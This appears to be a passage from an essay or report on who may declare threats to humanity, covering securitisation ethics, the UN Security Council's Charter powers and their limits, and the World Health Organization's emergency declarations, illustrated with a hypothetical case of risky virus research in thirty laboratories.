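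Just war theory traditionally requires a legitimate authority to declare war. Floyd leaves this condition out because in securitisation theory many actors besides states can securitise an issue. She thinks the conditions about sincerity and the referent object already exclude people who would use an emergency for their own benefit. Leaving it out is reasonable if an actor only wants to know whether it may defend itself or others, but the remaining conditions are not enough for a body that claims to bind everyone. Two bodies might sincerely apply all five conditions and still give opposite orders, one to stop the research and the other to continue the vaccine work. The laboratories would still need to know which body had the right to decide.

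The criminologist Ian Loader objects that Floyd's conditions require people to gather evidence and compare possible futures, but those who declare an emergency typically insist that there is no time to do so. A body could meet this objection by ordering a short halt on limited evidence and applying Floyd's conditions in full before renewing it.

### When the power becomes a duty

A body that may declare a threat might choose not to, perhaps because a powerful member objects. Floyd's *The Duty to Secure* (2024) considers when an actor must securitise. The chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* argues that the duty begins when less harmful options have been tried at least once and have failed, provided that the threat is real, the intention sincere and the response proportionate. Before then, an emergency response may be permissible, but the actor is free to choose another. Floyd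 thinks that trying the alternatives gives much better evidence than predicting their results.

In *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, Floyd (2019) considered a stricter and a looser rule for when states must act. Under the stricter rule, states would have to exhaust every alternative first, so they would never have a duty to act, because they could always negotiate a little longer. The looser rule would require them to act whenever emergency measures looked best, but then the measures would not really be a last resort. Floyd accepted that trying alternatives first could cause harm through delay.

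For threats to humanity, that harm could be enormous. In the research case, an escaped virus might be the clearest evidence that licensing had failed. Floyd allows an exception when an actor already knows that the alternatives will not work, as when missiles are on their way. The exception might apply to the laboratories if similar licensing schemes had repeatedly failed elsewhere, but not if the specialists only had a hunch that licensing would fail.

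Floyd assigns the duty first to those closest to the threatened people. States must protect their own populations. They also have duties to outsiders, but according to *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, heavy burdens and risks can override these. Regional organisations come next. In *Systemic Actors and the Obligation to Securitize* (2024), another chapter of the book, Floyd argues that the Security Council must act when these protectors fail or nobody else has been given the task. She considers the council's duty overriding because she regards the UN Charter as something like a social contract between the council and the people of the world.

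The comparison with a contract is strained, because governments signed the Charter, much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1945, and the people of the world cannot dismiss the council. Floyd has a better case that somebody ought to have the duty, since humanity has no other government to turn to. Baciu (2024), in *The Duty to Secure*, a review of the book, asks, "justness from which or whose perspective?" and thinks council members could still disagree about what justice required. In the research case, one member might see the experiment as reckless and another might see it as a vital defence, and both could cite a duty to protect people.

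### What would give a body the right to rule?

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Keohane tried to say when people who disagree about justice should still accept an international body's right to rule. By ruling they mean making rules and trying to secure compliance, for instance by penalizing violations. They did not think state consent was enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice but to agree. But they also thought it unrealistic to demand the kind of democracy that exists within some states. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of their proposal, places it in a literature on the widening gap between the power of international institutions and the justification for that power.

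Buchanan and Keohane's standard first requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also respect the most basic human rights, provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and live up to its own stated goals and procedures. The institution's claim to rule is weaker if a feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits. It must also give outsiders enough reliable information to judge its performance and challenge its goals. Buchanan and Keohane relied on journalists, campaigners and independent researchers to do much of this checking.

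The body in the research case would do well on benefits, since no government alone can close laboratories in eight countries. It would do badly on integrity if it exempted its largest funder's laboratories. Openness would be harder to judge, because publishing enough evidence to prove the danger might also help someone make the virus. Independent scientists could examine the secret evidence and report whether the public summary was honest. The public would then have to trust the scientists, but this is better than relying on the body's own word.

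Consent would be a bigger problem. The standard gives special weight to the consent of democracies, so a body could meet it without China's agreement. But China has about a sixth of the world's people and many advanced laboratories. If its government and citizens did not believe the body had the right to rule, it could have normative legitimacy and still fail to stop the research. To prevent a threat that any one country can create, the body would need acceptance from governments that many people would not regard as legitimate.

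The hypothetical body would need to meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard for institutions, and each of its declarations would need to meet Floyd's conditions. Both are necessary because a legitimate body can issue an unjustified order, and a dictator's order to close a dangerous laboratory might be justified without giving the dictator any right to command laboratories abroad.

Many democratic theorists would add that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. An escaped virus could kill anyone, so all of humanity has a claim to take part in the decision about the laboratories. Counting people instead of governments can change the result. Koenig-Archibugi used surveys from the euro crisis to estimate what EU citizens wanted regardless of nationality. In these estimates, the most popular package combined aid for the worst-affected countries with higher public spending, though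 less than a majority supported it. Governments bargaining for their own voters had instead made aid conditional on spending cuts.

Giving each person one vote would not settle who may declare a threat, because people have different things to lose. The viruses endanger everyone fairly evenly, but halting the research would be worse for a country where many children die of a disease it might prevent. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that equal votes do not make a law legitimate when people's stakes in it are unequal. Lefkowitz considers an alternative that leaves states some moral freedom to decide whether to join an agreement. This suits agreements on trade better than agreements on viruses, since a single country that stayed out of a virus agreement could endanger everyone else.

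### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry doubt that any body could speak for humanity. People have often used the word "humanity" to exclude others, as when colonisers classed some peoples as "savages" who belonged to nature. Governments have also justified wars and interventions as protecting human life. Even a definition that includes everyone can hide differences, because the people who create a danger are often not those most exposed to it. Hobson and Corry fear that a dominant group will present its interests as those of humanity, and that existing international hierarchies will determine whom emergency measures protect.

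In the research case, the body might declare rich countries' laboratories safe enough to continue and close those of poorer countries. Each decision could have a technical justification, but together they would leave the rich countries in control of the vaccines. Schmitt distrusted appeals to humanity, and adapted a saying of the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. Schmitt had his own reasons for attacking liberal internationalism, but his suspicion is reasonable when the same governments define the threat and escape the restrictions.

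The research case also shows how planetary security could lead to the world state that Hobson and Corry fear, even if no one proposed it. The body that stops the research needs inspectors in every country. If governments obstruct the inspectors, it needs ways to punish those governments, and if scientists work in secret, it needs informants or surveillance. Each power might seem a small practical step, but a body with all of them would perform some of the central functions of a state, and voters would never have had a chance to decide whether they wanted it.

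Cremer and Kemp make a related objection to existential risk research, arguing that its dominant approach defines the risk through values that few people share, including the belief that humanity should reach a very high level of technology. Under Bostrom's definition, people could live sustainably and fairly for another billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe because their technology had stopped advancing. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to enhance human beings. About 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey is weak evidence about the field because not all existential risk researchers are transhumanists, but the objection to the definition doesn't depend on the survey.

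The definition of existential risk could decide the research case before anyone examined the viruses. If humanity's potential depends on mastering biology, permanently halting the research might itself count as an existential risk, unless the definition covers only extinction. Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction separately from arguments about what kind of future is worth having, because people agree much more widely that extinction would be bad. An authority could follow this advice by limiting its powers to dangers that might kill most or all of humanity, which would leave it no mandate to act against a future its members merely found disappointing.

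Supporters of a global authority can reply that a few people already decide for everyone. The president of the United States can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, a power that Cremer and Kemp themselves call autocratic. In the research case, without an international body, eight governments and the directors of thirty laboratories would decide how much danger everyone else must live with, and the other 185 UN members would have no vote. Leaving the decision to states can therefore be less democratic than a vote in the General Assembly.

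Letting many people decide separately can also make an accident more likely. If each of the thirty laboratories had a 0.1% chance of an escape each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one escape would be about 3% a year. If each director decides alone whether the work is safe enough, the most optimistic one determines the risk for everybody, however cautious the other twenty-nine are. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse".

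The reply refutes the claim that the world has consented to the present arrangement, but it does not show that a global body would be safer. When many states hold power separately, people can flee a bad government and other governments can resist it, whereas a world body's mistakes would apply everywhere. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's size and severity. The correlation does not prove that emergency powers caused the deaths, but it is a reason not to assume that they save lives.

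Dispersed power protects well against tyranny but poorly against a dangerous virus, because a single escape could be enough for disaster. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for a narrow power to stop a specific activity for a limited time than for a power to watch or police the whole world. Hobson and Corry's objection would still apply to a narrow power if the strongest states exempted themselves. The body could close those states' laboratories too, to show that it was acting for humanity, but they are the states that could most easily refuse.

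## Does the UN Security Council already have this authority?

The UN Security Council can already issue orders that bind almost all states and override their other treaties. In theory, this is most of what a global authority over threats to humanity would need. But governments created the Council to keep the peace between states, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision. The Council has used its powers boldly against terrorists and weaker states, but has done very little about dangers from the permanent members.

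### From a threat to a binding order

The Council's powers come from the United Nations Charter, a 1945 treaty that now has 193 parties. In Article 24, the members give the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The hypothetical case of the thirty virus laboratories shows how the Council's powers work together.

Before giving any orders, the Council would have to determine under Article 39 that the research was a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council largely decides what counts as one. In 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, and it could probably do the same for research that might start a pandemic. Unlike most declarations of a global emergency, an Article 39 determination creates new powers, so the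 article is the closest thing in international law to a formal power of securitisation.

Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, such as a pause in the experiments, before it decides what to do. Under Article 41 it can order measures that do not involve force. The article gives cutting off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations as examples, and the Council has also used it to freeze bank accounts and set up criminal courts. The Council could order governments to close the laboratories and forbid every other country to sell them equipment.

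Article 42 allows the Council to use force if these measures are inadequate. The UN's founders expected member states to provide the Council with troops through special agreements under Article 43, but no state has ever made one. The Council cannot make states send soldiers, so it authorises willing states to fight, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, so the orders bind even the 178 members that have no seat on the Council at any given time. Article 2 normally bars the UN from intervening in a country's domestic affairs, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures, so a government could not refuse an order on the grounds that its laboratories were a domestic matter. It also could not cite a treaty that protected foreign investors in the laboratories, because under Article 103 Charter obligations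 prevail over those in any other international agreement.

Libya tested Article 103 after the bombing of an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988. Britain and the United States accused two Libyans and demanded their surrender. Libya refused, citing an aviation treaty that allowed it to prosecute suspects itself. In March 1992 the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. Two weeks later the International Court of Justice refused to protect Libya from these demands, taking the provisional view that Libya's duty to obey the Council came before any rights under the aviation treaty. Libya still held out for seven years, handing over the men only after a compromise that let Scottish judges try them in the Netherlands.

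### Limits within the Charter

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives the permanent members their veto. In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends how to settle it, but the Charter has no such rule for binding orders under Articles 41 and 42. A permanent member can therefore veto such orders against itself.

Any permanent member can also block the removal of the veto from the Charter, because Article 108 requires all of them to ratify an amendment. The United States proposed limiting the veto in its Baruch Plan of 1946, under which no state could have vetoed punishments for breaking nuclear rules. Governments did amend the Charter in the 1960s to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, but they left the veto unchanged.

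The Council has little power to limit weapons in general. Article 26 of the UN Charter makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, but it can only submit these plans to the member states, and it has never produced a worldwide one. But it can order a particular state to disarm if it considers that state a threat to the peace. In 1991, for example, it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons.

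The right of self-defence also limits the Council's authority. Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" to defend itself against an armed attack until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. Because this right is in the Charter, Article 103 does not override it. Article 51 also leaves open who decides whether the Council has done enough. A government that was attacked after closing its virus laboratories on the Council's orders would surely argue that the Council had not done enough.

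Bosnia made a similar argument in 1993, when it told the International Court of Justice that the Council's arms embargo was denying it the means to defend itself against genocide. The Council had banned arms deliveries to Yugoslavia in 1991 and kept applying the ban to Bosnia after it became independent. This helped the Bosnian Serb forces, which had inherited many of the Yugoslav army's weapons. The Court did not rule on the embargo, but Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed for the case, thought the embargo might no longer be binding.

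Lauterpacht relied on *jus cogens*, the small group of rules that no treaty may override, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. He reasoned that Article 103 can rank the Council's decisions above ordinary treaties but not above *jus cogens*. If the embargo was making other states unwitting accomplices to genocide, they might no longer have to obey it. Many international lawyers accept this principle, which would also forbid the Council from ordering a massacre to contain an epidemic. But no court automatically checks the Council's decisions against these rules, and the embargo on Bosnia stayed in place until the peace agreement of 1995.

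### How the Council began to legislate

The Charter gives the Council a role like that of a police force, which responds to particular wars and crises. Since 2001 it has also acted as a legislature. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, sees this as part of a wider pattern in which international organisations gain power suddenly and in full view during crises, without a treaty that formally grants it. Kreuder-Sonnen calls these gains "authority leaps". Earlier scholars had mostly studied "mission creep", in which officials slowly expand their work while governments are not paying attention.

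In an authority leap, an international organisation's decision-makers gain discretion by taking over others' tasks or escaping the usual checks, while the states and people they govern lose rights or legal protection. The decision-makers justify both changes as necessary in an emergency. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks that because international organisations depend on states' recognition, a leap requires at least the tacit consent of the most powerful members and will mainly burden others.

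His main example is Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted without public debate less than three weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Earlier resolutions had usually dealt with a specific conflict or country, but this one declared international terrorism in general a threat to the peace. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of people involved in it, tighten border controls and share intelligence, and it set no end date. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only a minority of states had joined, so governments that had chosen to stay out of the treaty now had to follow much of it.

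The United States wrote most of the resolution, with some help from the United Kingdom, and in effect exported its own counter-terrorism laws. Andrés Franco, a diplomat from Colombia, which then had a seat on the Council, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The permanent members had to change little at home. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, smaller developing countries suffered the worst effects, because their governments used the new duties to suppress domestic opposition.

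In 2004 the Council legislated again with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. This time other governments had a chance to object. The critics included Brazil, India and Pakistan, and almost all belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They argued that the Charter did not allow the Council to make general laws, that it was infringing other states' sovereignty, and that one body should not both write the rules and enforce them. Several international lawyers agreed with them that the Council could impose duties only in response to specific threats.

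The critics won a few changes to the wording, but they had little bargaining power because all five permanent members supported the resolution. Its supporters could also say that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction, which made complaints about procedure seem minor. Monika Heupel, in the essays by her and her colleagues, adds that the committee overseeing the resolution made it look routine by working with established arms control organisations and asking governments for reports like those they already sent to human rights bodies. The committee also gave potential opponents privileges in return for their support.

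In 2014, Resolution 2178 ordered states to act against people who travelled abroad to fight for groups such as Islamic State, and few people outside universities still questioned the Council's right to give such orders. In 2017, Resolution 2396 added further duties on border security, information sharing and criminal justice.

### Why emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen first explains this persistence, known as the ratchet effect, within states. Officials often control the secret information that would show whether a danger has passed. Judges hesitate to strike down measures that might prove necessary, and once a government has created new agencies and laws, undoing them takes a large majority.

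Emergency measures are even harder to reverse in international organisations. The powerful states that agreed to the measures usually benefit from them, and voting rules help these states block repeal. International law is also easy to bend, because few courts can hear a complaint without the accused state's consent, and a practice that breaks a rule can replace it if enough states accept the practice. Kreuder-Sonnen finds the same pattern in the euro crisis, when the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund gained power over the budgets and labour laws of indebted countries such as Greece and kept much of it. He also applies the theory to the World Health Organization's response to SARS in 2003.

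Kreuder-Sonnen chose these cases to show that authority leaps happen, so they cannot be used to estimate how often crises cause them. He leaves that question to later research. He does not think the ratchet is automatic, but the Council's rules make it likely. Resolution 1373 has no expiry date, so ending its duties would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. If it had an expiry date, the duties would end unless the Council renewed them, and any permanent member could veto the renewal.

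Kreuder-Sonnen argues that an emergency measure can be legitimate if it is proportionate and a last resort, but that a permanent power needs some form of democratic approval. The Council's power to legislate never received such approval. Most governments have since stayed silent, which is evidence that they tolerate this power, but they might do so because they agree with its aims or because they know they cannot remove it.

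Resolution 1540 is probably the nearest the Council has come to making law against a threat to humanity. It shows that fifteen governments can impose rules on the whole world without negotiating a treaty. But it aims only to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and does not require any country to give up nuclear warheads.

### Courts that questioned the Council

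No court has a general power to review the Council's decisions. People affected by those decisions have instead challenged the tribunals, governments and European institutions that carried them out. Five cases show how judges have treated the Council's claim that its decisions take priority.

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was the first person tried by the war crimes tribunal that the Council had created for the former Yugoslavia. He argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. The trial judges refused to examine this argument, but in 1995 the tribunal's appeal judges ruled that they could review whether the Council's decision was legal. They upheld the decision because Article 41 of the Charter was broad enough to cover a tribunal, but they also held that the Charter did not place the Council above the law.

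The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, did more damage to the Council's priority. A committee of Council members kept a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and every state had to freeze their assets. The committee added Kadi in October 2001 without giving him a hearing, and the European Union froze his money. A lower EU court held in 2005 that Article 103 prevented it from reviewing the freeze except for a breach of jus cogens, and it found no such breach. The EU's highest court overturned this ruling in 2008. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out the Council's orders, and that Kadi had not had a fair chance to defend himself.

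The Council's resolution still bound EU governments under international law after *Kadi*, and the judges did not claim to cancel it. These governments could therefore have a duty under the Charter to freeze someone's assets and a duty under EU law not to. Under Article 103, the Charter duty prevails in international law, but an EU court will apply EU law.

The European Court of Human Rights tried to avoid such a direct conflict. British forces in Iraq had held Hilal Al-Jedda for more than three years without charge. Britain argued that a 2004 resolution allowed this and that Article 103 put the resolution above the European Convention on Human Rights. The court disagreed in 2011. It presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so clearly, and it found that the resolution had permitted detention without requiring it, so there was no conflict between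 duties for Article 103 to resolve.

In *Nada* (2012), the Council's language was clearer. Youssef Nada, a businessman on the al-Qaeda list, lived in an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres inside Switzerland. The travel ban kept him from crossing Switzerland, so he could hardly leave. The court accepted that the Council had ordered the ban, but found that Switzerland had some freedom in how to apply it and should have done more to adapt it to his situation. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Switzerland's duty to obey the Council ranked above its human rights duties.

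The Swiss authorities had almost no such freedom in *Al-Dulimi* (2016). The Council had told states to seize the assets of senior members of Saddam Hussein's government, and its committee had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi as the former finance chief of the Iraqi secret services. The court held that the right to go to court was not jus cogens (a norm that allows no exceptions), which was a reason to let the Council's order stand. But the resolution had not expressly ruled out judicial review, so Swiss courts still had to check that the listing was not arbitrary. After this ruling, European states could no longer rely on the committee's listing alone.

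This resistance also changed the Council's procedures. In December 2009, a little over a year after the *Kadi* judgment, the Council created an ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to be removed from the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect automatically unless every committee member votes to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012 after such a review. The ombudsperson has no role in the Council's other sanctions.

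Both the rulings and the ombudsperson mainly protect individuals from mistakes. If the Council closed the thirty laboratories, a European scientist whose assets it had frozen might win a hearing, and the hearing could expose a weak case against one laboratory. But no court could overrule a veto or make the Council act.

### The climate veto of 2021

Climate change is a harder test than terrorism because the permanent members are among its main causes. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger asked the Council to adopt a resolution recognising climate change as a security risk. Earlier resolutions had mentioned the destabilising effects of warming in specific places, such as Iraq and several African countries. According to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*, this one would have been the first on climate change as a security risk in its own right.

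The draft was fairly modest. It would have made climate risks a central part of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict, but it did not tell any country to cut its emissions. The record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021) shows that 113 of the UN's 193 members co-sponsored it. Twelve of the Council's members voted in favour and China abstained, but India and Russia voted against, and Russia's veto defeated it.

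Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the draft would distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts and give powerful states a pretext to intervene. He argued that since climate change affects the whole world, the Council could use it to put almost any country on its agenda. He pointed out that 80 UN members had not supported the draft, and called the veto a form of insurance against decisions that ignored them.

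India objected to using the Security Council as the forum. Every country takes part in the UN's climate negotiations, which work by consensus, while the Council would leave the decisions to a few states, many of them among the largest historical emitters. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* reports that China's ambassador warned against the "securitization of climate issues" and said the draft resolution could give rich countries new excuses to avoid their responsibilities.

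India's argument is better than Russia's, which is easy to dismiss because Russia exports large amounts of oil and gas. Kenya partly shared India's argument, even though it voted for the draft. The Kenyan ambassador, Martin Kimani, noted that some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed weaker climate commitments at a conference in Glasgow the month before. He wanted the Council to deal with the major emitters as well as the countries that suffer from warming. Niger's ambassador answered the complaint that the Council was the wrong forum by asking why it had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 when the World Health Organization already existed.

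Shortly after the vote, two researchers, Krampe and de Coning, predicted that the veto would delay formal recognition by "another year or two", but the delay has lasted longer. Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), from an independent organisation that follows the Council, found that the only document the Council had issued on the general subject was still a presidential statement from 2011. The United States voted for the draft in 2021, but by 2025 it had strong reservations, as did China and Russia, so a similar draft today might face three vetoes. In a debate that November, summarised in the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*, the American representative wanted the UN to go "back to basics".

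Supporters have turned to smaller steps. In 2023 Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates launched pledges to include climate risks in the Council's ordinary texts (United Nations, 2024). The Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026) counts 11 missions whose work now reflects these risks. Such measures may help peacekeepers plan for droughts, but they do not reduce emissions.

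The General Assembly went further than the Security Council in May 2026, when it affirmed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, that states have a responsibility to protect people from climate change. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution (Frazin, 2026, *UN Affirms Responsibility To Mitigate Climate Change; US Votes Against*), which is not binding (Schonhardt, 2026, *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition*). The Security Council could have issued binding orders but was not willing to.

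### When a permanent member is the danger

The five permanent members own more than nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and China and the United States emit more greenhouse gases than any other countries. To reduce these dangers, the Council would have to act against states that can veto its decisions. Permanent members have vetoed resolutions against their own use of force, which suggests they would also veto these measures.

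On January 3, 2026, American forces entered Venezuela and removed its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Security Council held an emergency meeting two days later, but a month afterwards nobody had proposed a resolution in the Council or the General Assembly. Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast February 2026* (2026) contrasts this with the American invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. In both cases, other Council members forced the United States to use its veto, and the General Assembly then condemned the invasion by a large majority. European governments were more cautious in 2026, and some analysts thought they feared losing American support for Ukraine.

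The Council sometimes acts against only one side of a conflict. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran struck back at countries across the region. By August the Council had adopted one resolution on the war, which condemned Iran's retaliation. China and Russia had vetoed a draft that encouraged states to escort ships through the Strait of Hormuz, partly because they thought it could legitimise the use of force. The expectation of a veto can also stop a draft, so the number of vetoes cast understates how much the veto prevents. Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast August 2026* (2026) also describes a draft on clearing mines from the strait that had 138 co-sponsors but never reached a vote because a veto seemed likely.

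The Council can still discuss a permanent member's conduct, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. It can also pass the matter to the General Assembly, as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. The Assembly has since adopted eight resolutions on Ukraine, which isolated Russia diplomatically and gave other governments a common position. But the Assembly can only recommend measures, and Russia continued the war.

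Another approach is to agree on the consequences in advance. In 2015 the Council lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a deal about its nuclear programme, but added a "snapback" rule. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, but not to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in 2025. A similar rule could automatically restrict dangerous research after a warning from inspectors, if the permanent members accepted it before they knew whose laboratories it would affect.

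China and Russia, however, dispute that the sanctions on Iran lawfully returned, and do not recognise the committee that oversees them. The Council's members choose the heads of all sanctions committees together, so this dispute left every committee without a head for the first half of 2026. Under the snapback rule, no permanent member could veto the return of the sanctions, but these two could still refuse to accept it.

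The Council could therefore close a dangerous laboratory in a small country against that country's will, as long as no permanent member objected. It could order a permanent member to close one only if that member agreed, and a member that agreed could close the laboratory without an order.

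## What authority does the World Health Organization have in an emergency?

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare an international emergency without a vote, and no government can veto the declaration. But the Director-General can only recommend what governments should do. This combination of powers is almost the opposite of the Security Council's. In securitisation theory's terms, one official can make a security claim on behalf of the whole world, and each government then decides whether to act on it.

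### When governments controlled the reports

Since 1948, the World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member state has a vote, has been able to adopt health regulations by majority. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, whereas most treaties bind only the governments that choose to join them.

For decades the WHO used this power modestly. The International Health Regulations covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO could issue recommendations only after a government had reported an outbreak. Governments often kept quiet to protect their trade and prestige. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, foreign bans on its food and the loss of tourists cost it an estimated $770 million. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) describes the old system as giving each country a veto in practice.

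In the 1990s health professionals began sharing news of outbreaks online, and the WHO unofficially used their reports to find outbreaks that governments had not announced. Its officials also proposed extending the Regulations to every international health emergency. The talks made little progress because nobody could write detailed rules for diseases that nobody had seen, just as Schmitt argued that no law can specify an emergency in advance.

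### The travel warnings of 2003

SARS, a new and often deadly form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002 and reached about thirty countries within months. Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO soon heard about it from other sources. In March 2003 the WHO issued its first global alert, and its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called SARS a worldwide health threat.

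The WHO had always avoided criticising its members in public, but it now accused China of suppressing information. From April it also warned travellers to avoid Hong Kong, parts of mainland China and Toronto, although its members had never authorised it to issue such warnings. The affected governments protested but worked to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings. The WHO withdrew its Toronto warning after about a week.

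The WHO could not punish anyone, so the warnings worked only because travellers and airlines took them seriously. This pressure is strongest against places that depend on visitors, and it requires the public to trust the WHO more than a government that disputes its warnings.

The SARS outbreak was over by July 2003, and fewer than a thousand people had died. Scholars still disagree about how far the WHO had exceeded its powers, and some think a generous reading of its constitution could justify what it did. Its member states cared more that the response had worked. WHO officials presented the response as a model for future emergencies. The stalled talks on the Regulations soon succeeded, and in 2005 the members made the WHO's improvised powers law.

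### What the 2005 Regulations allow

The new Regulations took effect in 2007 and cover anything that might endanger health across borders. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finding that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO can also use reports from doctors, journalists and others, and ask the government to confirm them.

A "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but Article 49 gives the Director-General the final decision. The Director-General also picks the committee's members from a list of experts.

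The WHO's powers after a declaration are weaker. The Director-General issues "temporary recommendations", which are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed. Völkerrechtsblog's *Ebola and International Health Regulations* explains that Article 43 allows governments to go beyond these recommendations only if they justify doing so on public health grounds and notify the WHO within 48 hours. If the WHO finds a measure unjustified, the government is supposed to revise or drop it, but the WHO cannot penalize a government that refuses.

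If a virus escaped from one of the thirty virus laboratories and began to spread, the Director-General could declare an emergency. The Director-General might also be able to declare one earlier, because the Regulations cover events that create a potential for disease. But the Director-General could only advise the eight governments to close the laboratories.

### Swine flu and the vaccine contracts

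In the spring of 2009 a new influenza virus, known as swine flu, spread from Mexico. By mid-April Mexico had linked it to more than 60 deaths, and an unusual number of the dead were young adults. On April 25 the Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the first emergency under the new Regulations. On June 11 she declared a pandemic, which was a separate step under the WHO's influenza plans.

Twenty-two European governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that depended on the WHO declaring a pandemic. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, the second declaration directly triggered 11 of them, forcing governments to buy large amounts of vaccine they never used. In a survey of 27 European governments, 17 ranked the WHO's alert as their second most important reason for ordering vaccine, after scientific assessments. Most developing countries could not afford the vaccine, and the rich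 countries' orders left less of it for them.

Critics objected to how the WHO made its decisions. It kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, apart from the chair's, until after the pandemic ended in August 2010. Many members turned out to have close ties to companies that had profited from the vaccines and drugs. In early May 2009 the WHO also removed from its website a statement that a pandemic causes "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The remaining definition depended only on how far a disease had spread, so a fairly mild disease could count as a pandemic.

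The WHO replied that secrecy had protected the experts from outside pressure. It also argued that the words on the website had never been part of its formal definition, and that it had finished revising its pandemic guidelines before anyone identified the virus. Chan denied that commercial interests had affected her decisions. On the day she declared the pandemic, she had told the public that most patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

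The official review, published in 2011, found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the WHO. The reviewers accepted that the new wording matched the definition the WHO had intended, but they criticised the organisation for concealing the committee members' names, handling conflicts of interest badly and failing to dispel suspicions about the definition. The reviewers were not fully independent, since the Director-General had appointed them too. A separate inquiry in 2010 by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, had found grave shortcomings in the WHO's decision-making.

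Swine flu was milder than officials had feared, but epidemiologists later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. The declaration was defensible because the virus had spread around the world. The contracts were a worse decision because they tied the governments' spending to a declaration that did not depend on how dangerous the disease was.

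### The emergency trap

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think the response to SARS helped to cause the alarm over swine flu, through a mechanism they call the "emergency trap". Once an organisation has emergency powers, it no longer has to fight for them, so declaring the next emergency is easier. It is also more tempting, because people expect the organisation to use its powers in a crisis, and each declaration extends its influence. The ratchet effect keeps old powers in place, and the emergency trap leads the organisation to use them on new problems. They think international organisations are especially vulnerable because they face much weaker public scrutiny and fewer institutional checks than democratic governments do.

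The WHO's later record only partly fits this theory. Between 2014 and 2024 it declared seven more emergencies, over polio, Zika, COVID-19, two outbreaks of Ebola and two of mpox. But critics have more often accused it of waiting too long. Its committee on MERS, a deadly respiratory disease, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never recommended a declaration. The WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported it. In a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), the committee for that outbreak advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019.

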